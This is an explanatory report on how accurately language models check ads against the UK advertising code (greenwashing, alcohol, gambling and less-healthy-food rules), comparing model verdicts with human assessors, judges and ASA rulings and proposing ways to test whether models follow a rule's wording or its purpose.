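### Greenwashing in climate ads

Models went much further beyond human judgement in *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (Kubinec and Mahajan, 2025), a study of climate-related ads on Facebook and Instagram. The researchers asked six small open models whether each of 1,000 randomly selected ad texts engaged in greenwashing, which the prompt defined as making false or misleading statements about the climate impact of a product or practice. Three research assistants with social science degrees answered the same question.

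The estimated rate of greenwashing, based on the assistants' answers, was 1.6% (95% confidence interval: 0.9% to 2.5%). The models strongly tended to label more ads as greenwashing than the assistants did. Llama 3.2 3B's labels matched the assistants' most closely.

The comparison favored the assistants, who could spend up to five minutes searching for background on each ad, while the models had only the text and the advertiser's name. Whether a climate claim misleads usually depends on facts outside the ad. The prompt also allowed only a "yes" or "no", with no way to explain the answer, request evidence, or mark an oil company's claims as suspicious but unverified.

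The low base rate adds to the problem. If a model caught every greenwashing ad and wrongly flagged just 10% of the rest, it would still label 11.4% of the ads as greenwashing, about seven times the human rate. The over-classification therefore shows that these models weren't accurate enough to use individually on such a rare problem, but not necessarily that they had a crude bias towards "yes".

Kubinec and Mahajan responded by treating each model's answer as one of 15 noisy signals, which also included keywords and other indicators. They combined these in a statistical model that estimated how informative each signal was. It classified 3.1% of about 1.2 million ads as political greenwashing (greenwashing that serves to head off climate regulation) with high probability, and 18.7% as free of it with high probability. It left the other 78% undecided. The 3.1% is close to the human estimate,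 but that doesn't show that the method and the assistants would pick the same ads.

### A test made from ASA rulings

Of the published tests, the one by Kim and colleagues comes closest to testing models on real rulings. Their image set includes an advertising section based on 126 ASA cases. They took the facts and the broken rule from each ruling and used Google's image generators to produce ten images of each violation. They then made compliant versions by editing images to remove the violation.

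Eight models received the rules and judged the images. The table shows their results on the advertising section. The last two columns are calculated here from the paper's recall and F1. They are approximate because one of those measures may be based on violations and the other on cases.

| Model | Recall | F1 | Implied precision | Flags per real breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 96.7% | 0.70 | 55% | 1.8 |
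| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 91.9% | 0.67 | 52% | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.3% | 0.63 | 50% | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 82.8% | 0.63 | 51% | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.9% | 0.60 | 50% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.6% | 0.61 | 54% | 1.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 69.5% | 0.61 | 54% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 36.8% | 0.45 | 57% | 0.7 |

The last column shows the number of flags divided by the number of breaches, which equals recall divided by precision. A figure above 1 means the model flags more than it should. The model in the ASA's trial would score 1.6.

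Recall ranged from 37% to 97%, but implied precision stayed between 50% and 57%. The models with the best recall were no less precise than the others, which suggests they were better at checking ads rather than just stricter. Close to half of what each model flagged was wrong. In some of these cases, the model may have cited the wrong rule for an ad that did break the Code, since models got credit only for naming the rule the ad had broken.

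These figures don't measure how often the models would agree with the ASA on real ads. The generated images are based on the ASA's own descriptions, so the violations may be easier to notice than in the original ads. The ASA never ruled on the edited versions. The set also has no cases where the ASA rejected the complaint. Gemini's lead calls for some caution too, because one of the image generators was a Gemini model, and its pictures may be easier for related models to interpret.

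The same paper shows that better instructions can reduce both kinds of error. Its method, GUARDEN, uses GPT-5.4 to break each rule into simple yes-or-no questions about what is in the picture. Another model answers them with help from tools that detect objects and read text, and program code combines the answers using "and", "or" and "not". With this method, GPT-5.4 mini's recall on the advertising section rose from 37% to 80% and its implied precision from 57% to 80%, so the number of flags nearly matched the number of real breaches. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method applies explicit rules and can't reason by analogy from past cases, which regulators often do.

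### Is over-flagging a general pattern?

In most of these studies, the models flagged more ads than they should have. The ASA's model did, as did seven of the eight in the test based on rulings, and the small models flagged far too many ads for greenwashing. But GPT-5.4 mini flagged too few, and in the Dutch influencer study, GPT-5 nano missed more hidden ads when it had more legal text.

Outside advertising, the tendency to find violations is weaker still, and models don't all share it. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) asked ten models to score compliance with the EU's AI Act from 1 to 5 and compared their scores with the median score from human experts. Five models were more often too strict than too lenient, and the other five were the reverse. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too strict in 30% of cases and too lenient in 10%, while GPT-4o was too strict in 5% and too lenient in 42.5%.

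An instruction can also make the same model stricter. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsher, its strict and lenient mistakes came closer to cancelling out, with its average bias towards leniency falling from 0.46 points to 0.13. But its scores became less accurate overall, with its average error rising from 0.56 points to 0.64. A regulator whose checker raises too many false flags could similarly reduce them by telling it to be more lenient, but might lose correct flags as well.

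A model's strictness can also depend on the rule. In another part of their study, Kim and colleagues showed a model images from a social media test and asked about rules that the images didn't break, according to the labels. The model wrongly reported a violation 53% of the time for Meta's rule on dangerous organisations, but only 3% of the time for its rule on adult sexual exploitation. GUARDEN reduced the average rate of false violations across all 16 rules from 12% to 2%. The researchers attribute the problem partly to the rules' wording, which can push a model towards finding a violation. They didn't repeat this test with the CAP Code, but its rules also use loaded terms such as "irresponsible" and "offence".

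The past rulings in the ASA's prompt might also have made its model stricter, since most rulings find a breach. The ASA could test this by running the model on the same ads without the rulings, or with equal numbers of compliant and non-compliant examples.

Over-flagging is therefore better understood as a common result of screening ads for rare breaches than as a permanent trait of language models. More accurate models and better methods should reduce it, but a regulator would need to measure both precision and recall on its own mix of ads to know by how much.

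### Newer systems without newer scores

The ASA has greatly expanded its monitoring since the alcohol trial. According to its page *Active Ad Monitoring system*, the system processed more than 60 million ads in 2025 and supported over 30 projects. The Media Leader's *ASA’s AI monitoring system processed twice as many ads last year* reports that 68 formal rulings that year were linked to the system, or 23% of all those the ASA published. These figures show that the system helps to find cases worth pursuing, but they don't measure its accuracy, because they don't include how many ads it flagged wrongly or how many breaches it missed.

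The European Advertising Standards Alliance (EASA), a network of advertising self-regulators, also launched a monitoring tool in April 2026 that can cover more than 6.5 million ads a month (EASA, *AdLibra*, 2026). No precision or recall figures for that tool appear to be public, and the ASA doesn't seem to have published any newer than those from the alcohol trial.

Also, no published study appears to have scored a current frontier model case by case on the original ads behind a regulator's rulings. The alcohol trial used real ads without Council verdicts, and Kim and colleagues took their labels from rulings but did not use real ads. Neither included ads that drew complaints the Council considered and rejected, so nobody has shown whether a model can tell such ads from the ones the Council bans.

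The ASA is best placed to run such a test. It has the original ads, including those behind complaints it closed without a ruling, and the advertisers' replies. Its staff could judge a mixed set without knowing what the model had flagged.

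## Testing whether a model follows a rule's wording or its purpose

A checker's agreement with the regulator on most ads may not show whether it follows the rules' wording or their purpose. Suppose the two lead to different verdicts on only ten of a test's 200 items. A checker that follows only the wording and makes no other mistakes will score at least 95%, and so will one that follows only the purpose. Ten such items are too few to tell these checkers apart reliably, so the tester needs to write more items where wording and purpose conflict.

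Researchers have now given language models mixed cases that were first written for experiments on people.

### Dogs, parrots and simple rules

In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) report five experiments on 13 models. One of their stories is about a restaurant that bans dogs to stop pets disturbing customers. Each story has four endings, and the researchers wrote a new version of each to match the published one.

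| What the ending breaks | Published version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and purpose | A man brings his unruly dog | A woman brings her noisy dog |
| Only the wording | A blind man brings a well-trained guide dog | A disabled man brings a well-behaved service dog |
| Only the purpose | A man brings his naughty monkey | A woman brings her squawking parrot |
| Neither | Colleagues meet over dinner | Two friends have lunch |

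The other stories are about vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and shooting wild animals. After each ending, people and models rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that the person had broken the rule.

The new versions tested for memorisation. The published stories, and people's reactions to them, were online before developers trained the models. In the first experiment, 115 people and 240 runs each of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B judged either the published stories or the new versions. None of these models could have seen the new versions in training.

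Repeated runs of one model usually vary less than answers from a crowd. To narrow that gap, the researchers tried ten levels of randomness, or temperature, for each model and chose the one that brought the spread of its answers closest to the spread of human ratings. The best settings ranged from 0.4 for Claude to 1.8 for GPT-4o. Even at these settings, the average standard deviation was between 0.57 and 0.70 points for the models, compared with 1.16 for people, though the difference was statistically significant only for Claude and GPT-4o. Fifty runs of one model are therefore a poor substitute for fifty assessors, especially on mixed cases, where a tester wants to see how people split.

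The rule's wording and purpose both affected every model's ratings. Breaking the wording raised the models' ratings by 3.1 to 4.2 points on the published stories and 2.6 to 3.5 on the new ones, compared with 3.1 and 2.8 for people. Breaking the purpose raised the models' ratings by 1.7 to 2.6 points on the published stories and 2.4 to 3.2 on the new ones.

The researchers had expected the two sets of stories to produce the same results, but both people and all four models gave the wording slightly less weight in the new stories. It's hard to see how a model could have produced that difference from memorised answers to the old stories.

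The second experiment used four newer and cheaper models: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3. The researchers varied the system prompt and reversed the rating scale. Under every prompt and scale, the rule's wording and purpose both still affected the models' ratings, and wording had the larger effect. The models' average ratings also correlated strongly with people's (median about 0.91).

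That correlation is less reassuring than it seems because half of the cases used to calculate it are ordinary ones on which nearly everyone agrees. The invented ratings below compare people who are torn over the mixed cases with a model that mostly follows the rule's wording.

| What the ending breaks | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and purpose | 6.5 | 7 |
| Only the wording | 4.5 | 6.5 |
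| Only the purpose | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 1.5 | 1 |

The correlation between these columns is 0.88, even though the model gives confident answers in both cases where people disagree. A tester should therefore look at such cases separately.

### How two models judged the mixed cases

The third experiment gives figures for the mixed cases alone. In earlier research, people who had to answer within four seconds gave more weight to purpose than people who had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Nunes and colleagues told the models about the same time limits, although this couldn't change how long the models had to process each question. The table shows roughly how often two of the models said the person had broken the rule.

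| Model | Time limit in the prompt | Only the wording broken | Only the purpose broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Answer within 4 seconds | 89% | 18% |
| | Reflect for 15 seconds | 98% | 24% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Answer within 4 seconds | 54% | 46% |
| | Reflect for 15 seconds | 70% | 49% |

Claude nearly always followed the rule's wording in these cases, while Gemini was much more evenly split between wording and purpose. If used to check ads for compliance, the two models might have agreed on nearly every ordinary ad but approved very different ads when a rule's wording conflicted with its purpose.

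The irrelevant time limits had no detectable effect on GPT-4o or Llama. In the fourth experiment, they affected all four of the newer, cheaper models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash changed in the same direction as people. The human results were public, so the models may have memorised them, but the effects of the time limits depended much more on the prompt than the effects of wording and purpose did.

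The fifth experiment replaced the pretend time limits with real differences in reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. It tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and the open model GPT-OSS 120B at low, medium and high effort. All five responded to both wording and purpose at every level, and effort made no detectable difference to how three of them responded.

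Nunes and colleagues report a shift towards purpose at higher effort in the other two, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-OSS. For Claude, the effect of breaking the wording fell from 0.79 at low effort to 0.69 at high effort, where 1 would mean that the wording decided every verdict. That fall doesn't by itself show that purpose had more influence. GPT-OSS found more violations at low effort than at medium or high, and the size of the change depended on the type of case. The researchers also read a small sample of the reasoning that some models produced before answering. Most of it was about the wording, even in cases where only the purpose had been defeated.

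These experiments give good evidence that models can use a rule's purpose when they are told what it is. Every story included the reason for the rule, but readers of an advertising code often have to work out the reason themselves, as with CAP's age limit of 25 in gambling ads. The rules were also one-line bans like those on signs, and the models were compared with ordinary people's judgments, not with what a court or regulator would decide.

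### GPT-5 and 61 judges

Legal experiments can be designed to have a correct answer. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klerman (2023) gave 61 US federal judges a case to decide, and the judges reached the legally correct outcome 52% of the time. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 the same case, and it reached the correct outcome in all 200 runs.

In the case, a driver injures his passenger, who suffers $750,000 worth of pain, scarring and other non-financial harm. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska doesn't. The accident happens in one state, but both people live in the other. The judge has to decide which state's law applies.

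A court's location determines how it chooses which state's law to apply. Wyoming courts follow a rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened, while South Dakota courts follow a standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters designed the case so that this would be the state where both the driver and the passenger lived. They also varied which state was the accident site and which was the home state, and whether the driver or the passenger was more sympathetic. This made eight versions, and GPT-5 judged each one 25 times.

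| Court | Designed answer | Judges who reached it | GPT-5 runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Law of the place of the accident | 10 of 13 | 100 of 100 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Law of the shared home state | 22 of 48 | 100 of 100 |

The judges' figure is as low as 52% partly because almost four in five of them had the harder version, set in an imaginary South Dakota court. If the eight versions counted equally, the figure would be 61%.

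The design can't establish that judges follow rules better than standards, although the table seems to show it, because the two courts' laws differ in content as well as form. Wyoming's rule points to the place of the accident, while South Dakota's standard points to the shared home. Judges who simply thought the place of the accident should decide would appear to follow the law in Wyoming but not in South Dakota. Spamann and Klerman did find that judges under the standard tended to apply the law of the place of the accident.

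GPT-4.1, another model that Posner and Saran tested, followed the standard 100% of the time and the rule 0% of the time. It chose the shared home state whatever the court's law was, so the difference probably doesn't reflect a special respect for standards. To separate the effect of a law's form from that of its content, the experiment would also need a court with a firm rule favouring the shared home and one with a flexible standard that pointed to the place of the accident.

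Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 both had perfect scores. The other models ranged from 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 50% for GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout. No model and neither group of judges favoured the more sympathetic person to a statistically significant degree.

Sympathy did matter in an earlier experiment with 31 federal judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), the judges decided an appeal by a military leader convicted of aiding war crimes. Some read about a remorseful defendant and others about one who mocked the court. The rates at which the two groups upheld the conviction differed by 45%, while the precedent the judges received had no detectable effect.

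In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran gave the appeal to GPT-4o, which did the opposite, following the precedent and disregarding the defendant's character. Law students had done much the same. The researchers then returned to the version of the appeal in which GPT-4o had always upheld a sympathetic defendant's conviction, and told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks that morality and policy properly influence judges. It upheld the conviction again and used policy arguments to explain why the precedent was a good one.

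### Mistakes or discretion?

GPT-5's perfect score is an advantage over the judges only if the judges were wrong, and Posner and Saran doubt that they always were. South Dakota's standard lists several factors, including where the injury happened and where the parties' relationship was centred. A comment on the standard suggests that a shared home state is "likely" to be the right choice, which leaves room for exceptions. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place there. Spamann and Klerman reply that South Dakota's courts have applied the standard so consistently that choosing the shared home state has become something like a rule.

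Some judges may also have wanted to avoid an unfair result. The intended answer was to apply the Kansas cap in 46% of the judges' cases, but the judges applied it in only 31%. The gap was 8 percentage points under the rule and 17 under the standard, as expected if judges disliked the cap and the standard gave them more room to avoid it. With so few judges, though, this could be chance.

The judges' written reasons suggest that many of the departures were mistakes about the law rather than considered exceptions to it. Of the 26 judges who departed from the designed answer in South Dakota, 14 thought that the driver and passenger lived in different states. The driver had moved after the accident, but the law depends on where people lived when it happened. Some judges may have accepted this misreading because they wanted to avoid the cap, but the experiment can't show that.

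Posner argues more broadly that following the law strictly is not the same as judging well. In an April 2026 lecture, he noted that AI decides cases much as law students do, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*). On this view, experienced judges have learned when a rule would produce a bad result, and the legal system depends on them sometimes refusing to apply it.

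Students might apply a precedent better than judges in an hour-long exercise and still be much worse at running a trial, which weakens the comparison between them. There is also evidence that departures from the law can do harm. *Judge AI* describes a study of bail in New York, where the law tells judges to consider only whether a defendant is likely to flee. Kleinberg and colleagues found that following a statistical model's predictions could have reduced jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. Judges did worse partly because they also considered the seriousness of the charge. Posner and Saran reply that bending a statute in this way may be a normal part of judging and may help keep the public's confidence.

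Advertising regulation settles part of this dispute by giving the ASA Council the final say on what the Code means. The Council is therefore following the Code when it departs from a rule's wording to serve its purpose, but it can still get facts wrong, such as the date of an ad or the size of a disclaimer, as the judges did with the driver's home. When a model disagrees with a ruling, a tester should check whether the Council was serving the rule's purpose or made a factual mistake before counting the disagreement against the model.

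### Why the results don't conflict

The models in the first set of experiments responded to the purpose of a rule, while GPT-5 looked like a strict formalist, someone who decides by the law alone. These results are compatible because the experiments set different tasks.

Nunes and colleagues asked whether someone had broken a simple rule, and compared the answers with ordinary people's intuitions. The guide dog question has no officially correct answer. The car accident case did have one, and the main temptations to depart from it were a likeable character and an unpopular cap on damages, neither of which is the purpose of the rule that decides which state's law applies. GPT-5's score shows that outside considerations didn't draw it away from the law, but it doesn't show how GPT-5 would treat an ad that satisfies a rule's wording but defeats its purpose.

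A formalist doesn't necessarily read rules literally. Rule 1.2 of the CAP Code requires ads to follow the spirit of the Code as well as its letter, so even a strict formalist has to consider purpose when applying it. GPT-5 has already followed a broadly similar instruction, when South Dakota's standard required it to weigh several factors. It may therefore apply rule 1.2 well, but a test about a car accident isn't enough to show that.

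Reading a rule broadly is different from reading it for its purpose. A broad reader of "no dogs" might ban both the guide dog and a toy dog, while a purposive reader would let both in and stop the parrot. He and colleagues found that most of their models read rules broadly by default but read a few narrowly, so a tester can't assume that results for one advertising rule apply to the rest.

### One poster in four versions

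No published test of this kind seems to exist for advertising rules, but a tester could build one from a simple rule such as 18.19, which covers stating the alcohol by volume (ABV) of alcohol-free drinks. The rule's evident purpose is to let people who avoid alcohol see that an "alcohol-free" beer may contain a little.

A hypothetical poster advertises an alcohol-free beer with a strength of 0.5%. The picture, brand and slogan stay the same, and only one line in large type changes.

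| Line on the poster | Wording | Purpose | Literal reader | Purposive reader | Expected under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No line, and no strength given anywhere | Broken | Defeated | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| "0.5% ABV" | Satisfied | Served | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| "Contains a little alcohol. Not suitable if you avoid it completely." | Broken | Served | Breach | No breach | Breach |
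| "ABV: 1/200" | Satisfied | Defeated | No breach | Breach | Breach |

The poster with the warning gives people the information they need but doesn't state the ABV. The poster with the fraction states the ABV accurately and in large type, but many shoppers wouldn't realise that 1/200 means 0.5%, or even that the beer contains alcohol.

The last column follows from rule 1.2, which requires an ad to satisfy both wording and purpose. The checker should be asked whether the poster breaks the rule, not whether the ASA would pursue it.

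The question should also cover only rule 18.19, read together with rule 1.2. Otherwise, a checker could reject the fraction under the rules on misleading advertising, which might be fair but wouldn't show how the checker had read rule 18.19.

The tester, not the ASA, set these expected verdicts, so human assessors should judge the posters too. Each assessor should see only one version of each poster, because anyone who sees all four will guess what the test is about. If most assessors think "1/200" is clear enough, that wording doesn't defeat the rule's purpose, and the tester needs a better example.

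A checker might also reject the fraction just because it looks strange. A fifth poster reading "0.5% ABV (1/200)" would test for that, because it looks almost as odd but gives the strength in a form people understand. A checker that flags this poster too is probably reacting to the fraction.

### Scoring the four versions

One poster can't show much, so suppose the tester makes four versions of 40 different ads, with a variety of warnings and obscure ways of stating the strength. The score compares how often the checker finds a breach when an ad defeats only the purpose with how often it does so when nothing is wrong:

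purpose sensitivity = breach rate (only purpose defeated) − breach rate (neither)

There is a matching score for wording:

wording sensitivity = breach rate (only wording broken) − breach rate (neither)

A checker that always follows only the wording scores 1 for wording and 0 for purpose, and one that always follows only the purpose scores the reverse. A checker that applies the Code as written scores 1 on both. The invented results below show how many of the 40 ads in each group were judged breaches.

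| | Assessors' majority | Checker A | Checker B | Checker C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both broken | 40 | 40 | 39 | 40 |
| Neither broken | 1 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| Only wording broken | 33 | 38 | 12 | 38 |
| Only purpose defeated | 35 | 8 | 34 | 36 |
| Wording sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Purpose sensitivity | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

On the 80 ordinary ads in the first two rows, Checker A gives the expected verdict on 78 and Checker B on 77, so a normal accuracy test would barely distinguish them. The mixed ads show that A goes largely by a rule's wording and B mostly by its purpose. A would allow 32 of the 40 ads that defeat the purpose, while B would allow most of the ads that break only the wording.

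Checker C catches more of the purpose-only ads than B does, but it also flags 14 ads with nothing wrong. Both measures subtract false alarms, so a checker that flagged all 160 ads would score 0 on each.

Averaging the effect of purpose over all four versions, as psychologists often do, would be less useful here because it would not distinguish between two kinds of checker. A checker that flags an ad when it breaks either the rule's wording or its purpose would get an average effect of 0.5 for each. So would a checker that flags an ad only when it breaks both. With the scores above, the first gets 1 and 1, and the second, which misses every mixed case, gets 0 and 0.

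With forty ads, Checker A's purpose sensitivity of 0.15 represents a difference of six ads and has a margin of error of about 0.14 either way if the versions are treated as independent. The tester should also run every version on the same model at about the same time. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* describes experiments by Carissa Chen in which commercial models' answers to questions of legal meaning changed over a few months, and even after an irrelevant remark about the colour red. If the tester ran the ordinary posters in March and the mixed ones in June, a change in the model could look like sensitivity to purpose.

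The tester can learn more by repeating the test with three prompts: one that has only rule 18.19, one that adds rule 1.2, and one that also explains what rule 18.19 is for. Suppose Checker A's purpose sensitivity stays at 0.15 with the first two prompts and rises to 0.80 with the third. Then it can apply a purpose it is given, as the models did with the restaurant's ban on dogs, but it doesn't work out the purpose for itself. The remedy would be to state each rule's purpose in the prompt and have people who know the Code check those statements.

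## Where verdicts diverge

Some ads are hard to judge even when a rule's wording and purpose agree. An edge case is an ad that competent assessors could reasonably judge differently, or that the rule's drafters did not foresee. Sorting edge cases by what makes them hard helps a tester see what a checker lacks, because a checker that misinterprets a joke needs a different fix from one that lacks information about who paid for an ad.

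| What makes the case hard | Example | What a checker would need |
|---|---|---|
| The ad only implies its message | A nightlife ad promising "The night of your life" | Similar ads that the regulator cleared, as well as ones it banned |
| The rule depends on who finds the ad appealing | A betting post featuring Thierry Henry | Current data on his young followers |
| The deciding fact is outside the ad | A betting ad that appeared for the search "self-exclusion bookies" | The search phrase |
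| Consumers understand the ad differently | A cartoon M&M | Evidence of what different people take it to mean |
| The rule is new | A Lindt ad in a supermarket's search results | Guidance, the latest rulings and details of payment |

Many ads belong in more than one row. The Lindt case, for instance, also depended on a fact outside the ad.

### Implied meaning

In the ASA's alcohol trial, staff put about 2% of ads for alcoholic drinks in a "grey area". Some of these ads subtly suggested that alcohol was essential to an event or a lifestyle (rules 18.2 and 18.3). Others implied that alcohol brings confidence, connection or attractiveness (rule 18.5), or came close to showing irresponsible behaviour or appealing to children (rules 18.10, 18.11 and 18.14).

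The ASA recreated one of the ads, which had the line "The night of your life", flying underwear and a cartoon animal. The model flagged the line as implying that alcohol was the key to an exceptional experience, and the underwear as linking alcohol with seduction. It also flagged that the "bright, whimsical cartoon animal could strongly appeal to under-18s". Staff agreed that the ad raised concerns but thought it would probably need further investigation.

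Each of the model's reasons starts from something in the ad, but inferring a message from it is difficult. "The night of your life" might mean that drinking makes the night, or only that the venue expects a good party, and the model didn't explain why it chose the worse reading. By contrast, the slogan "Get Pounded on Smirnoff" needs little interpretation, and staff agreed with the model about that ad, which was aimed at students, without asking for more investigation.

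A much cruder checker that flagged any cartoon near a drink could have produced the same reason about the animal. The ASA's five examples can't rule out that the model works this way, because staff agreed with the concern it raised in each one. But staff found no possible breach in about six in ten of the ads the model flagged. Publishing a few of those mistaken flags, with the model's reasons, would show much more about how it interprets implied messages.

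The best test material is a group of similar ads with different verdicts. Osborne Clarke's *ASA trials AI monitoring of ads at scale in the alcohol industry* mentions four ads on Zara's website that the ASA assessed for whether the fashion models looked unhealthily thin. The ASA found two of the ads irresponsible and cleared the other two. A checker can't separate them by advertiser, topic or medium, so it has to judge how each picture presents the person.

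### Who the ad appeals to

The CAP Code bars gambling ads that are likely to appeal strongly to under-18s. Football appeals to both adults and children, so the ASA often has to decide how strongly a particular footballer appeals to children.

In October 2025 the ASA ruled against a Sky Bet ad featuring Gary Neville, a retired player who is now a pundit. In May 2026 it cleared a Betway post featuring Thierry Henry, also retired. According to Osborne Clarke's *Offside* (2026), Henry's profile wasn't enough to establish strong appeal. Under the ASA's *Enforcement Notice Gambling ads with strong appeal to under 18s*, the test for former players turned pundits is whether their wider work and social media profile indicate a significant number of under-18 followers, which can't be determined from a photograph.

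On the day of the Betway ruling, the ASA also published *Cyan Blue Odds Ltd*, a ruling on two Instagram posts from the odds comparison site Oddschecker. One pictured Harry Kane and stated that he had attracted 32% of bets on the 2026 Ballon d'Or. The other pictured Erling Haaland and named Norway as the most backed team for the World Cup. Betting statistics are unlikely to appeal strongly to children, so any strong appeal had to come from the players. Browne Jacobson notes that the ASA has publicly said top-flight footballers are likely to be high risk. A model can learn this guidance, but players retire and move clubs, and the model's knowledge may be a year or more old.

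A checker that treats a celebrity's followers and an advertiser's followers as the same kind of evidence will also misjudge some cases. CMS's *ASA upholds complaint against Eaton Gate Gaming Ltd t/a Kwiff* describes how the betting company Kwiff defended a post featuring the racing driver Lewis Hamilton with figures on the ages of its own followers. The ASA accepted the figures but upheld the complaint, because the platform's users declared their own ages and the post could therefore have reached under-18s. A celebrity's young followers are evidence of strong appeal to under-18s, but an advertiser can't rely on its own adult followers as a defence unless the medium excludes under-18s entirely.

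The ASA has also changed its mind about strong appeal. In June 2025 it ruled against Ladbrokes ads for a rewards scheme called "Ladbucks", but in April 2026 it replaced that ruling with one that cleared the same ads (CMS's *ASA reverses decision on Ladbrokes “Ladbucks” ads*). It still saw parallels with video games but now considered them too broad to create a strong appeal (Focus Gaming News' *UK ad watchdog reverses ruling against Ladbrokes Ladbucks campaign*). Adult loyalty schemes also use tokens, and the Ladbucks looked like poker chips, in dark colours, with no cartoon characters or fantasy themes.

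A checker that called these ads a breach would have been right in 2025 but wrong a year later. A model with older training data may have memorised the withdrawn verdict. Cases like this belong in a test set, but getting one wrong is weak evidence of poor judgement.

### Facts outside the ad

Evans (2026), in *ASA upholds complaint over betting affiliate ad targeting self-exclusion search*, describes a case in which the ad's content mattered much less than the search it appeared for. Optival, a betting affiliate, ran a search ad for the "Top 15 Betting Sites UK", which appeared on 10 August 2026 when someone searched for "self-exclusion bookies". Self-exclusion lets gamblers have betting companies turn them away, so the ASA considered that this person probably wanted to cut down or stop gambling, and might be vulnerable.

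Optival replied that it hadn't targeted the phrase and that the ad platform must have matched the ad to it automatically. The ASA still upheld the complaint in October under rule 1.3, the general duty of responsibility (*ASA Rules Against Affiliate Ad On Self-Exclusion Search* (2026)).

A checker given only the ad can't detect this problem. A tester can turn the case into a pair of test items by keeping the ad the same and changing the search to "best betting sites". A checker that flags both versions is reacting to the gambling content, and one that passes both isn't using the search phrase.

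Before publication, no search phrase exists, so the checker would need the campaign's targeting settings, including its negative keywords (searches the advertiser has told the platform to avoid). A model could look for gaps in the negative keywords, but automatic matching will still produce combinations that nobody thought to exclude.

### Whose understanding counts

Consumers interpret the same ad differently. In a 2025 ruling, the ASA relied on how a significant minority of consumers would understand the ad, so a claim may be a problem even if most people read it correctly.

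A checker that considers only how a typical consumer would read an ad could miss a significant minority who are misled. Suppose 70% of readers understand a claim correctly and 30% are misled. The checker could give the typical reading every time, so repeating the question wouldn't reveal the other 30%. A tester could ask it to list the plausible readings and estimate how many people would take each, then compare its estimates with a survey. The checker would still have to judge how large a minority is significant, because "significant minority" doesn't specify a percentage.

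The new food rule covers paid online ads only if consumers could identify a specific "less healthy" product. Mars argued that an Instagram post with a cartoon M&M promoted the brand in general. Freeths' *A cartoon M&M is a less healthy food* reports that the ASA disagreed, because consumers would recognise the yellow, oval character as a Peanut M&M.

By contrast, the Thorntons egg that the ASA cleared was a realistic image. In the ASA's *Ferrero UK Ltd*, Thorntons argued that the egg was generic and that the link led to a range of eggs. Its Easter range had seven eggs, according to Asian Trader's *ASA rejects complaint over Thorntons chocolate egg ad*.

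A checker could easily get both cases backwards by assuming that a realistic picture shows a product and a cartoon only evokes a brand. Including the Costcutter ruling in the prompt would encourage that mistake, because the ASA cleared the cartoon-style eggs in that case and ruled against the photographs of packaging. With so few rulings available, a model may pick up a pattern unrelated to the rule.

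### New rules with few precedents

The ASA cleared four brands and found against two in its first rulings under the less-healthy-food rule, according to Lewis Silkin's *Less healthy food ads* (2026). Few ASA rulings clear an ad, so these are unusually useful for testing language models.

The ASA cleared five KFC ads that had drawn 28 complaints. The ads featured a burger, Pepsi Max and breaded chicken frying in oil, but KFC confirmed that none of the products shown counted as high in fat, salt or sugar. The ASA also cleared an influencer's post for German Doner Kebab on nutritional evidence. A Diet Coke just visible at the edge of the frame didn't change the outcome (Bristows' *ASA's first LHF rulings clarify identifiable product test in food advertising*).

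A checker that goes by what looks unhealthy would probably flag both. To judge correctly, it needs the official nutrient score of every product in the ad, and sometimes of products that aren't in it. Mishcon de Reya's *Less healthy, more scrutiny* (2026) advises advertisers to check their whole range for less healthy variants that consumers couldn't tell apart from the one pictured. In the ASA's *Iceland Foods Ltd* ruling, one banner showed a beef joint, spring rolls, a tub of sweets and chicken skewers, so a checker would have had to look up all four.

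The November rulings on Sainsbury's website also raised the question of what counts as an ad. Business Quarter's *ASA rulings expose retail advertising risks* (2026) explains that, under the guidance, the ban generally doesn't cover ordinary product listings on supermarket sites.

| | Tony's Chocolonely | Lindt |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the search results | First three positions | Fifth |
| Appearance | Three individual products | Twice the size of nearby listings |
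| Marked as sponsored | Yes | No |
| Advertiser's argument | Guidance generally excludes listings on retail sites | The ad promoted the brand |
| ASA's answer | Tony's had paid for better positions for identifiable products | The ad identified a specific product |

A screenshot of the Tony's listings includes a sponsorship label, so a checker could work out that someone had paid. The ASA knew about the payment in the Lindt case because Lindt confirmed it. The Lindt listing's unusual size was a clue, but a retailer might enlarge a listing for its own reasons. A checker who sees only the Lindt screenshot should therefore answer that the ad needs investigation.

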